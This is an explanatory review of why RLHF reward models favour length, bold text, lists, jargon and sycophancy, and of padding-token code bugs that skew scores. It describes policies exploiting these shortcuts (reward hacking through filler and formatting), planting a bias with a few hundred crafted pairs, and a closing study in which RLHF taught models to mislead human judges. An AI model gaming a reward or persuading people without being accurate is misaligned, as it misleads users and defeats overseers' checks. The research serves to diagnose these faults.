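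As a partial check on whether the judge simply favored longer outputs, the researchers also sampled eight outputs from the starting policy and kept the longest. On RLCD, these outputs averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of comparisons, while the length-only policy's outputs averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. On WebGPT, the longest of eight won 48%, while the length-only policy's outputs were shorter and won 56%. Removing the KL penalty made the length-only policy's outputs much longer on both datasets and lowered its win rates to 53% and 51%. So length alone did not determine the judge's choices. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and so led the policy to lengthen its outputs by making them more descriptive.

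The check doesn't rule out length bias, though. The judge might favour fluent text of moderate length and mark down rambling. On Stack, the longest of eight won 57% of the time, almost as often as either trained policy, so the check provides very little evidence there. The safest conclusion is that the judge could barely distinguish a policy trained on thousands of preference labels from one trained on a token count. Either the reward models had added little, or the judge couldn't detect what they had added. Human comparisons would have helped to settle which.

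The rest of the evidence doesn't depend on the judge, because the correlations and the non-length gains come from the reward models' own scores. Those scores show what the reward models rewarded, but they can't show whether the outputs got better or worse. According to the judge, all three PPO policies improved on their starting points, so this experiment doesn't demonstrate policy degradation in the strict sense.

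### Balancing the data

Better evidence that the length bias did harm comes from removing the imbalance in the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs from each group until the longer response was chosen as often as it was rejected. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

After the WebGPT training pairs were balanced by length, the correlation with length went from 0.72 to −0.13, and accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because balancing left less training data and the test pairs were still imbalanced, which put a model that ignored length at a disadvantage. Even so, the reward model could evidently learn little from the data besides length.

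On Stack the correlation dropped to −0.09 and accuracy to 61.9%. A policy trained with this less accurate reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's 203. It beat ordinary PPO, which used a reward model with 70% accuracy, in 57% of comparisons. Any bias the judge had towards length would have worked against this policy, so the result is more convincing than any of the win rates for longer outputs.

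The result on RLCD was the opposite. Balancing meant that length no longer predicted the label overall in the training data, but the correlation between length and reward score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The policy's outputs got a little shorter, and it won only 44% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. Longer replies may still contain more of something else that the reward model scores highly, such as detail, in which case scores would keep rising with length.

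The researchers looked for another cause in how reward models learn. They trained each one for five epochs and, leaving out the noisy first epoch, recorded how far it scored the chosen response above the rejected one in every training pair. They averaged these margins for each pair, grouped pairs with similar margins, and counted how often the longer response was chosen in each group.

The reward models gave the two responses in most pairs nearly equal scores, which means that they learned little from most of the data. When they scored one response much higher, it was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the chosen response in the data. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, where length also accounted for nearly all of the gain from PPO.

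Large margins of this kind are hard to justify from the data. If the longer response wins 55.7% of the time, length alone justifies a lead of only 0.23 points. A wider margin would make sense only if a very large difference in length predicted the label much better than an average one. The researchers' explanation is that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response happens to be the preferred one, influences training disproportionately.

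Two further tests suggest that the direction of the bias comes from the preference data and not from PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses neither a separate reward model nor PPO, also lengthened outputs on all three datasets (from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT). When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO didn't make the outputs longer. A short refusal is often the harmless answer. The outputs did eventually start to look strange, so this reward model probably had other shortcuts.

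### A second study from the same year

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found length bias in reward models trained on HH, even though the average difference in length there is small. They described length as a confounder because it is associated with the qualities people want in a response and also affects the labels, for example when annotators favour longer answers. Like Gao and colleagues, they warned that this association can hold in the test set but fail in the policy's responses.

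Their results also show that the correlation between reward and length is a poor guide to how much a policy's outputs will grow. They trained reward models and policies from three language models. With BLOOMZ, the correlation was 0.39, and PPO lengthened the outputs by only 2%. With LLaMA, the correlation was 0.28, and outputs grew by 7%. With Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the correlation was only 0.18, but outputs grew by 34%. Three models aren't enough to establish a pattern, but a weak correlation clearly doesn't guarantee stable length.

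Unlike Singhal and colleagues, Shen and colleagues had people judge some of the outputs. They trained another reward model with a method meant to keep length out of its score. The Alpaca policy trained with this reward model produced outputs 15% shorter than the ordinary PPO policy's. Its win rate against that policy, counting ties as half, was 57% with human annotators, 60% with GPT-4 and 61% with AlpacaFarm. People judged only a small number of samples, but their judgments agree with the Stack result that a policy can improve when its reward model relies less on length.

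### Length bias in current reward models

By 2024 the bias looked nearly universal. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* tested ten widely used reward models on detailed, ordinary and concise versions of GPT-4's answers. All ten scored the detailed versions highest and the concise versions lowest. But the detailed versions may also have contained more information, and the paper calls it an oversimplification to attribute people's preferences to length alone.

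Since then, developers have curated training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models. Four are recent and score near the top of their class. The fifth dates from 2023, is built on an older language model called DeBERTa, and was trained without this curation. The table gives the models' results before the researchers applied any correction of their own.

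| Reward model | Correlation with length, all prompts together | Correlation with length, within a prompt | Correct answer preferred when concise | Correct answer preferred when wordy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
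| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The first column gives rank correlations across all the responses in RewardBench 2. These look high, but they mix responses to different prompts. The second column gives correlations calculated separately for each of 512 open-ended prompts, with 64 responses per prompt. For those same prompts, the average absolute correlation is 0.32 when all the responses are pooled and 0.10 within prompts. Only differences within a prompt can affect which response best-of-n selects.

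The within-prompt correlations are the fairer comparison with Singhal and colleagues' 0.55 to 0.72, and they are far lower. Differences between the experiments must explain some of the gap, because the DeBERTa model also has a within-prompt correlation of only 0.168 despite its obvious length bias in the maths test. Fein and colleagues took their responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used different prompts. They also didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning, so their figures don't measure how much longer a policy's outputs would become.

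The last two columns of the table come from grade-school maths questions. The researchers paired an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of similar length, and then with a wordier version of the same correct answer, averaging 477 words. DeBERTa scored the concise correct answer above the incorrect one about half the time, no better than chance, but did so 84% of the time with the wordy version. The four newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy, with AllenAI-Llama-8B falling from 81% to 56%. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. A policy trained on such a reward model might learn a bias towards short answers and leave out useful working.

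Other measurements also show that recent reward models don't simply pick the longest response. *PIKA* (2025) scored five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.31 between score and length across all the responses. The longest response scored highest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length isn't the dominant factor in the scores, which seems right, though length still had some influence.

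Reward models trained without a correction still show a strong length bias. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 40,000 preference pairs. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, its scores correlated with length (0.488), and it ordered only 33.6% of pairs correctly, much worse than guessing. It ordered 61.7% of the benchmark's normal pairs correctly.

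Training without learned preferences may still push models towards longer responses. Some developers now score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which outputs also grew longer when models were trained this way. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer responses to the same prompt tended to meet more of them. The study found no such link with length for criteria that required something to be absent.

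The figure from Duan and colleagues probably overstates the effect of length alone. By design, RM-Bench makes the rejected responses in its hard part both longer and better formatted than the chosen ones. A reward model that favours headings and lists would fail on the same pairs, and its scores would appear to follow length.

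## Formatting and other surface cues in preference data

To distinguish a preference for formatting from a preference for length, researchers need pairs of responses that have the same content and differ in only one feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built such pairs in *From Lists to Emojis*, then traced the preference for formatting from the data to reward models and then to policies. They studied seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links, and an affirmative opening such as "Sure".

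### Formatting in chosen and rejected responses

The researchers first counted how often each pattern appears in the preferred and rejected answers of preference pairs. The human labels came from 49,865 pairs from LMSYS-Arena, a collection of real conversations in which users picked the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4's labels came from 169,927 pairs from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a language model's answers with its own.

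| Pattern | Human labels: chosen | Human labels: rejected | GPT-4 labels: chosen | GPT-4 labels: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |

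Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger than people's. Their figures support this for length and bold text. But for lists, the ratio of chosen to rejected is almost the same for people (1.23) and GPT-4 (1.24), and for exclamation marks it is higher for people. The two collections also use different prompts and responses from different language models. Every AlpacaEval pair includes an answer from GPT-4, so if those answers often win and often use bold, bold text will be common among the chosen responses regardless of whether the judge prefers it.

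Counts like these can't show whether the formatting influenced anyone's choice, so the researchers took responses that contained a pattern and removed it, leaving the content unchanged. They made 200 pairs for each pattern except length and had several preference models choose between the two versions. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the pattern won, counting a tie as half a win. A judge with no preference would score about 50.

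| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 71–76 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

The paper gives two different figures for GPT-4 Turbo on lists. FsfairX is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. ArmoRM scores several qualities separately before combining them. This seems to have protected it from most of these cues, but it still scored the bold version higher 98% of the time.

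Like held-out accuracy, a win rate ignores the size of the gap between scores. Reward models almost never give two different texts the same score, so when the texts differ only in bolding, even a tiny weight on bolding can decide nearly every pair. GPT-4 Turbo could declare a tie, and did so for 53% of the list pairs.

FsfairX provides the best evidence that these preferences come from the data. In its training collection of 700,000 pairs, bold text, lists, links and affirmative openings are more common in the chosen responses, while emojis and exclamation marks are more common in the rejected ones. FsfairX's preferences matched the direction of the imbalance for all six features, though some of the imbalances were very small. For example, exclamation marks appeared in 15.4% of chosen responses and 15.9% of rejected ones, yet FsfairX scored the version without them higher 71.5% of the time.

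The preferences of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on labels from UltraFeedback, match its training data less closely. Zhang and colleagues describe them as consistent with the data. But Zephyr favoured exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they are slightly more common among UltraFeedback's rejected responses. It also chose the bold version only 37.5% of the time, although bold text is slightly more common among the chosen responses.

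Formatting can also outweigh a difference in content. In one paper's example, GPT-4 compared two correct answers about the length of a building's shadow and ranked the more rigorous one higher. It reversed its ranking when parts of the other answer were in bold. The paper has only two such examples, and the winning answer isn't wrong in either.

### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

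Zhang and colleagues next planted a bias. They took about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted those that contained the patterns under study, and trained a reward model on the rest, starting from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They then trained more reward models on the same data plus a few extra pairs. Each extra pair matched a response with the pattern, marked as chosen, with a copy without it, marked as rejected.

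| Extra pairs, relative to the original data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Because the researchers had deleted some of the original pairs, 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, and 0.14% is at most about 100, which was enough to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%.

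Ordinary preference data probably wouldn't have such a sharp effect. The two responses in a planted pair differ only in the pattern, so no other feature can lower the loss, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicts it. The researchers also built the test pairs the same way. Responses in an ordinary pair differ in dozens of ways, which weakens the link between any one cue and the label. Still, the result is consistent with what Singhal and colleagues suggest, that a small set of easy pairs can have a disproportionate effect on what a reward model learns about length.

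A reward model could choose the response with bold text every time and its RewardBench score would barely drop. Zhang and colleagues found that in every category, fewer than 2% of pairs have bold text in only one of the two responses.

### From the reward model to the policy

The researchers used these reward models in three ways, starting with best-of-n. A chat-tuned version of Llama 3 used bold text in 42.8% of its responses and lists in 57.1%. With a reward model that had both planted biases, choosing the response it scored highest out of 256 raised those shares to 51.9% and 64.4%. The reward model with no planted pairs also raised both.

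These increases are small for a reward model that gave the bold version the higher score in 83% of matched pairs. With 256 candidates, many prompts must have had at least one response with bold text, and a reward model that scored responses mainly on bold would have selected it. Bold evidently had a modest effect on the score compared with the other differences between responses.

Training had a larger effect. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that had only supervised fine-tuning and almost never used bold. They trained it against the reward model with both planted biases, using PPO, one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts, or three rounds of DPO on 20,000 prompts each, with fresh responses each round. They also measured two policies from earlier projects, which had started from the same model but used reward models trained on larger preference datasets.

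| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | Win rate, adjusted for length | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Earlier project, DPO in rounds | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| Earlier project, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

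PPO raised the share of responses with bold text from about 1 in 270 to more than 1 in 5. In the earlier projects, nobody deliberately biased the reward models, yet one of the resulting policies used bold even more often.

The gap between one round of DPO and three shows how a rare formatting feature can become more common. DPO learned from the best and worst of five sampled responses to each prompt. If bold text is equally likely on every prompt, a starting rate of 0.37% means that only about 2% of prompts yield at least one response with bold text. After the first round the rate was roughly 4%, which raises that share to about 19%. Each round therefore gives the reward model many more chances to favour bold text in the next. A single long round doesn't have this effect, because all its responses come from the starting policy.

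Zhang and colleagues argue that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content. They didn't measure both to test this, but as with length, it is plausible because a policy can add bold text to an answer on any subject.

None of this shows that the answers got worse. The win rate nearly tripled under PPO, but some of that gain may come from formatting, because the judge was a version of GPT-4 and the win rate was adjusted for length but not for formatting. Scores on grade-school maths fell under PPO in both projects but rose under DPO, even for the policy that used the most bold text. The drop therefore seems to have more to do with PPO than with formatting.

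### Cues other than formatting

Reward models also respond to features of the prose itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, any oddities introduced by rewriting were less likely to favour one side. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the same public data from Skywork.

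On average, the preference models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%. A vague answer in this study might say that exercise supports health and enhances well-being, while a specific one might say that it reduces visceral fat and lowers the risk of diabetes. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices.

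The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too. The models disagreed with people in only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. A strong preference for a surface feature is therefore not always a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues' target of 50% may be wrong for some kinds of formatting.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that justifies a lead of 0.64 points, twice as much as a 58% imbalance justified for length. The link was much weaker for jargon, at 54.4%, or 0.18 points, but the reward models still developed a clear preference for jargon that people didn't share. The study didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show how far a policy would pick up these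 habits.

When AI models supply the labels, their biases enter the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily rely less on such cues. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured how five surface features related to reward scores before trying to reduce their influence. They had three reward models score five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest. The table shows how often the higher-scoring response had more of each feature, excluding pairs with equal amounts.

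| | GRM (2 billion parameters) | FsfairX (8 billion) | INF (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 89.0% | 86.7% | 96.6% |
| Top response is longer | 54.9% | 63.2% | 50.8% |
| More paragraphs | 55.9% | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| More words shared with the prompt | 55.5% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| More exclamation marks | 67.6% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| More bold text | 65.3% | 67.1% | 66.8% |

INF, the largest and most accurate of the three, has almost no preference for longer responses but favours bold text as often as the others do, so removing one shortcut evidently doesn't remove the rest.

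These figures don't isolate the effect of each cue, because they come from natural responses, where features often occur together. FsfairX's top responses had more exclamation marks slightly more than half the time, but in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, the model usually gave the version without them a higher score. Something else in the responses with more exclamation marks must have raised their scores.

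Shinoda and colleagues used DPO to train Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on pairs that each reward model had labelled, and the responses became longer and more densely formatted. Length rose by 16 to 26%, while bold markers per response rose by 26 to 43%. With INF's labels, responses grew by 26% even though INF had labelled the longer response as better in barely half of its pairs. Extra formatting or detail may account for the added length.

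INF was also ten points more accurate than FsfairX on RewardBench, but this made little difference to the policies. INF's advantage in AlpacaEval win rate ranged from zero to about four points across two policies, with and without adjustment for length.

A reward can favor cues that nobody would think to measure. In April 2026, OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins so often, in a post quoted at length in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). Use of the word had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same problem.

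The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in all other responses. The habit also spread to responses outside that personality. According to OpenAI, later training can reinforce a rewarded tic, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as examples or preference data. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, so it instructed its coding tool not to mention goblins. It isn't clear whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs, so this may not be an example of the same fault, but it does show a small stylistic preference in a reward spreading through a widely used product.

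### How little of the text accuracy requires

If surface cues carry much of the information in preference labels, a reward model should be able to do well when trained on only part of each response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by truncating the responses in the training data. A 2-billion-parameter reward model scored 75.85% on RewardBench when trained on full Skywork responses, 75.88% when trained on the first half of each response, 76.35% on the first 40%, and 69.92% on the first quarter.

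Although the totals are nearly identical, using half of each response lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 73.2% and raised accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 77.7%. Halving the responses lowered total accuracy by less than a point on a second dataset and raised it by six points on a third. With DPO, the length-adjusted win rate was also nearly the same, at 24.9% for full responses and 25.2% for halves.

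A good opening can be a sound reason to prefer a response. If one answer starts by claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the rest is unlikely to make up for the error. But a reward model trained on only the first half of each response can still use most of the shortcuts, because the longer response remains longer after both are cut in half, and the first half often shows whether a response uses lists or bold text. The model has also had no examples of answers that start well and go wrong near the end, and this gap doesn't show in its overall RewardBench score.

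The prompt also seems to matter surprisingly little. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's HH dataset, then tested it while hiding more and more of the context (the earlier conversation and the user's latest message), starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 71.9% with half of it hidden, and 68.5% with 90% hidden. With only the last 3% visible, accuracy was still 61.8%, so the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing.

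The first drop is small largely because the information needed to judge a response tends to come near the end of a conversation, which was removed last. The result at 97% is harder to explain this way, since so little of the user's message can have remained in most conversations.

Dou and colleagues also edited some conversations so that a good response no longer suited them, and found that the reward model still scored the response highly. In one case the score rose from 2.87 to 2.95. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. A better test would check whether the reward model ranked the unsuitable response below a suitable one for the edited conversation.

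The accuracy figures don't have this problem, because they compare responses within the same conversation. They suggest that the reward model can often identify the chosen response using only the responses.

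## The case that the fault is in the code: scores taken over padding tokens

A reward model can also favour longer responses because a programming error includes padding tokens in its score. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a response ends with a special end token and padding tokens fill the remaining positions up to a standard length.

### Reading one score from many positions

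A reward model built from a language model computes a value at every position, including padding, and the code has to turn these values into one score. In most such models, each position has access only to itself and earlier ones, so among the real tokens, only the last has a value that can reflect the whole prompt and response. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for using the last token in *You Only Judge Once*, which describes a reward model for images and video.

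The code must first find the last real token. Suppose a text of five tokens sits in a batch eight positions wide. With positions numbered from zero, the text occupies positions 0 to 4 and the padding occupies positions 5 to 7. The code can find the first padding token, at position 5, and subtract one to get position 4. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, when they rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments from scratch. The code can also add up the attention mask, which has a one for each real token and a zero for each padding token. The total is 5, and subtracting one again gives position 4. Nadaf (2026) uses this method in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying how reward models work inside.

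Developers often read the score at the end token, as Lambert notes. In experiments from 2021, adding such a token to every text clearly improved preference models on all the datasets tested. The researchers suggested two reasons. One or two final words can reverse the meaning of a text, so a token marking the end helps the model score it. Without that token, the model also has to predict at each possible stopping point whether the text is over.

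Huang and colleagues applied the training loss only at the end token, so the model's values at other tokens were not trained as scores. They printed some of these values for a summary ending in "leave me alone?". The 1-billion-parameter reward model gave −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. Only the last value is the summary's score. Code that read the value one position early would return 0.24, and code that averaged the eleven printed values would return −3.9.

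### When padding enters the average

Some reward models do average over tokens (mean pooling), which isn't a fault in itself. Yang and colleagues compared using the last token with mean pooling on six benchmarks and got average accuracies of 64.8% and 64.6%. *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (2024), which trains a reward model to score each token separately, masks out the padding and averages over the remaining tokens.

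The trouble starts when the code averages without a mask. Let a reply have L real tokens with an average value of m, and let padding with a value of p extend it to a width of T. Then

score = (L/T) × m + (1 − L/T) × p

Suppose two equally good replies have 128 and 384 tokens, ignoring the prompt for simplicity. If m = 1 and p = −1, their scores depend on the width of the batch.

| Width of the batch | Score of the 128-token reply | Score of the 384-token reply |
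|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 0 | does not fit |
| 384 | −0.33 | 1 |
| 512 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

At a width of 512, the longer reply scores one point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means the reward model predicts that an annotator would pick the longer reply 73% of the time, although the two are equally good.

The formula treats the padding value as a constant. In a real model, that value may vary with position, and it may also carry some information about the response if the padding positions have access to the text before them. The numbers therefore illustrate how the error works, but the error in a real reward model could be much smaller or less regular.

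Adding up the token rewards causes a similar problem even when the mask is correct. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) points out that if every token has a positive reward, longer sequences naturally have larger totals, which can bias the reward model towards ranking them higher.

### How training sets the direction of the error

Nothing in the formula requires padding to have a lower value than real tokens. The preference data decide that. When a chosen and a rejected response have the same average value m and the same padded width, the chosen one leads by

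(L of chosen − L of rejected) × (m − p) / T

Training adjusts the model to increase this lead. Lowering p relative to m increases it when the chosen response is the longer one, and raising p does so when the chosen response is shorter. Longer responses are chosen somewhat more often in most preference datasets, so overall, training lowers the padding value.

The gap doesn't have to be large. Suppose the longer response wins in 58% of pairs, the two responses always differ by 100 tokens, and the width is 512. The loss is lowest when the longer response scores 0.32 points higher, which requires a gap of about 1.65 between m and p. If annotators preferred shorter answers, the gap would have the opposite sign and the policy would learn to write them.

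With this error, the reward model therefore mostly learns from an imbalance already in the data, and a reward model with correct code can learn the same preference from the text. The padding adds a ready-made count of the tokens. This reasoning assumes that the error was present during training. If a developer trains a reward model correctly and then runs it in a different program that averages over padding, p is whatever the model happens to compute at positions excluded from the loss, so the resulting bias could be in either direction.

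As with other kinds of length bias, held-out accuracy is unlikely to reveal the error, and it may even fall when a developer fixes the code. Checking a few examples one at a time won't reveal the error either if the program pads each batch only to its longest text. A batch of one then has no padding, so both replies in the table score 1.

A policy can raise its faulty score by adding filler. Suppose it adds one token with value q to a reply that has room for it. The faulty score changes by (q − p)/T, where p is the value of a padding token and T is the padded width, so the score rises if q is greater than p. The correct average changes by (q − m)/(L + 1), where m and L are the reply's average and length before the addition, so the average falls if q is less than m. If the 128-token reply gains 256 tokens with a value of zero, its faulty score at a width of 512 rises from −0.5 to 0, while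 its correct average falls from 1 to 0.33.

Half a point is a strong incentive when the KL penalty is weak. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05, at which the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the long version relative to the short one by e^10, or about 22,000. If the program pads replies to a fixed width, the incentive disappears once they fill that width. If it pads to the longest reply in each batch, that reply has no padding and all the others lose points, so the policy gains by writing the longest reply.

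### Related errors at the end of a response

Many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad it. TRL, an open-source training library, does this if the developer hasn't specified a padding token, according to its *reward trainer* documentation. This does no harm if the code keeps track of which positions are real. But a program that looks for the first padding token and reads the score one position before it will find the end token and read the score at the last word. In the example from Huang and colleagues, it would return 0.24 instead of 0.65. If a conversation has an end token after every turn, the search might stop at the end of an earlier turn, and the score would then not depend on the final response at all.

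Using the same token for padding and for the end of a response can also lengthen responses without involving the reward model. Supervised fine-tuning normally ignores padding, so if the end token counts as padding, the policy gets no training in when to stop and often keeps writing. Huang and colleagues advise against sharing the token for this reason, and warn that it could add to the growth in length that other researchers have seen in RLHF.

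Which side the padding goes on also matters. Programs usually pad prompts on the left before generating text, so that the response can continue from the end of the prompt, but they often pad on the right when training the reward model. After Huang and colleagues adjusted the attention mask to allow for this, the two layouts gave almost the same scores, differing by about 0.0005 on average for their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model.

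Code that assumes the wrong padding side can read the score from the wrong position. Suppose a program finds the last token by adding up the mask and subtracting one, but a batch 512 tokens wide is padded on the left. For a text of 128 tokens, it reads position 127, where that token and everything before it are padding. For a text of 384 tokens, it reads position 383, two thirds of the way through the text. Any text that fills less than half of the width gets a score based only on padding.

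*DeepSpeed-Chat RLHF 阶段代码解读(1)*, a Chinese walkthrough of Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat training code, quotes a code comment noting that OPT, a family of models from Meta, has a padding token at the start of every text. The program therefore has to look for the second padding token to find where the text ends. If it looked for the first, it would find padding at position 0 and subtract one to get −1, which Python, the language of the code, treats as the last position in the row. For any text that doesn't fill the row, that position is padding, and the program would give no error message.

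Cutting a text to the maximum length can remove its end token, and long responses are the most likely to lose it. The effect on their scores depends on the values the reward model computes at ordinary tokens. In the models that Huang and colleagues examined, these values were almost always negative. TRL avoids the problem by dropping any pair in which either response exceeds the limit, 1,024 tokens by default. The reward model then never trains on longer responses, though the policy may later write them.

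A policy can also reach its length limit before it produces an end token. Huang and colleagues regard the reward as undefined in that case and replace it with −1, which is meant to encourage shorter, finished summaries. A fixed penalty works only if finished summaries usually score above it. For one post in their paper, the largest reward model gave −1.66 to the human-written summary and −3.42 to the starting policy's, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher than either.

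Another error can arise when the program computes the loss by comparing the chosen and rejected responses token by token. If one has 128 tokens and the other 384, and the comparison runs to the end of the longer one, two thirds of it compares real tokens with padding. When the longer response is the chosen one, the reward model learns to score real tokens higher than padding. According to another comment quoted in the DeepSpeed-Chat walkthrough, the loss covers only the differing tokens "before padding", which could mean the padding of either response. The damage may be limited if the program reads the final score at the last real token, because that score then excludes the padding values.

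### Two documented cases

Bugs in reward-model code are common. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that a user of RewardBench's software found that a reward model's accuracy changed with the batch size. It was 42.9% with one pair per batch, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three. The developers stopped other work to investigate.

They found several causes. One type of model had no working support for batches, but the software gave no warning. Many public reward models had the wrong number of outputs, and some users had applied the wrong conversation format. Small rounding differences affected nearly every model. Truncation also removed end tokens from some texts, including two of the five in one printed batch.

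The developers turned off truncation and moved the padding to the left. Without these changes, the model in the complaint had an accuracy of 43.1% with a batch size of 1 and 47.7% with a batch size of 5. With them, its accuracy was 46.6% and 46.7%, if the post's slightly unclear labels mean what they seem to. Some variation remained even for a strong reward model, whose accuracy rose from 76.4% with a batch size of 1 to 77.6% with a batch size of 20, a difference of 11 pairs out of 985. Interconnects concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most results of this kind.

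This case doesn't demonstrate the mean-pooling error. When the developers put five copies of the same text in one batch, the scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74, although copies of equal length need no padding. In the runs without the two changes, the average score of the chosen responses stayed at 2.637 when the batch size went from 1 to 5. If padding had been included in an average, larger batches would probably have shifted that figure. The pairs that changed order were more likely near-ties. The developers also didn't train any policies, so the case shows that reward models were measured unreliably, but not whether a policy would have become worse as a result.

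The other case does involve a trained policy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, reported that RLHF made language models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. In one experiment, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The experiment showed policy degradation, since accuracy fell slightly during training while the reward model's score rose.

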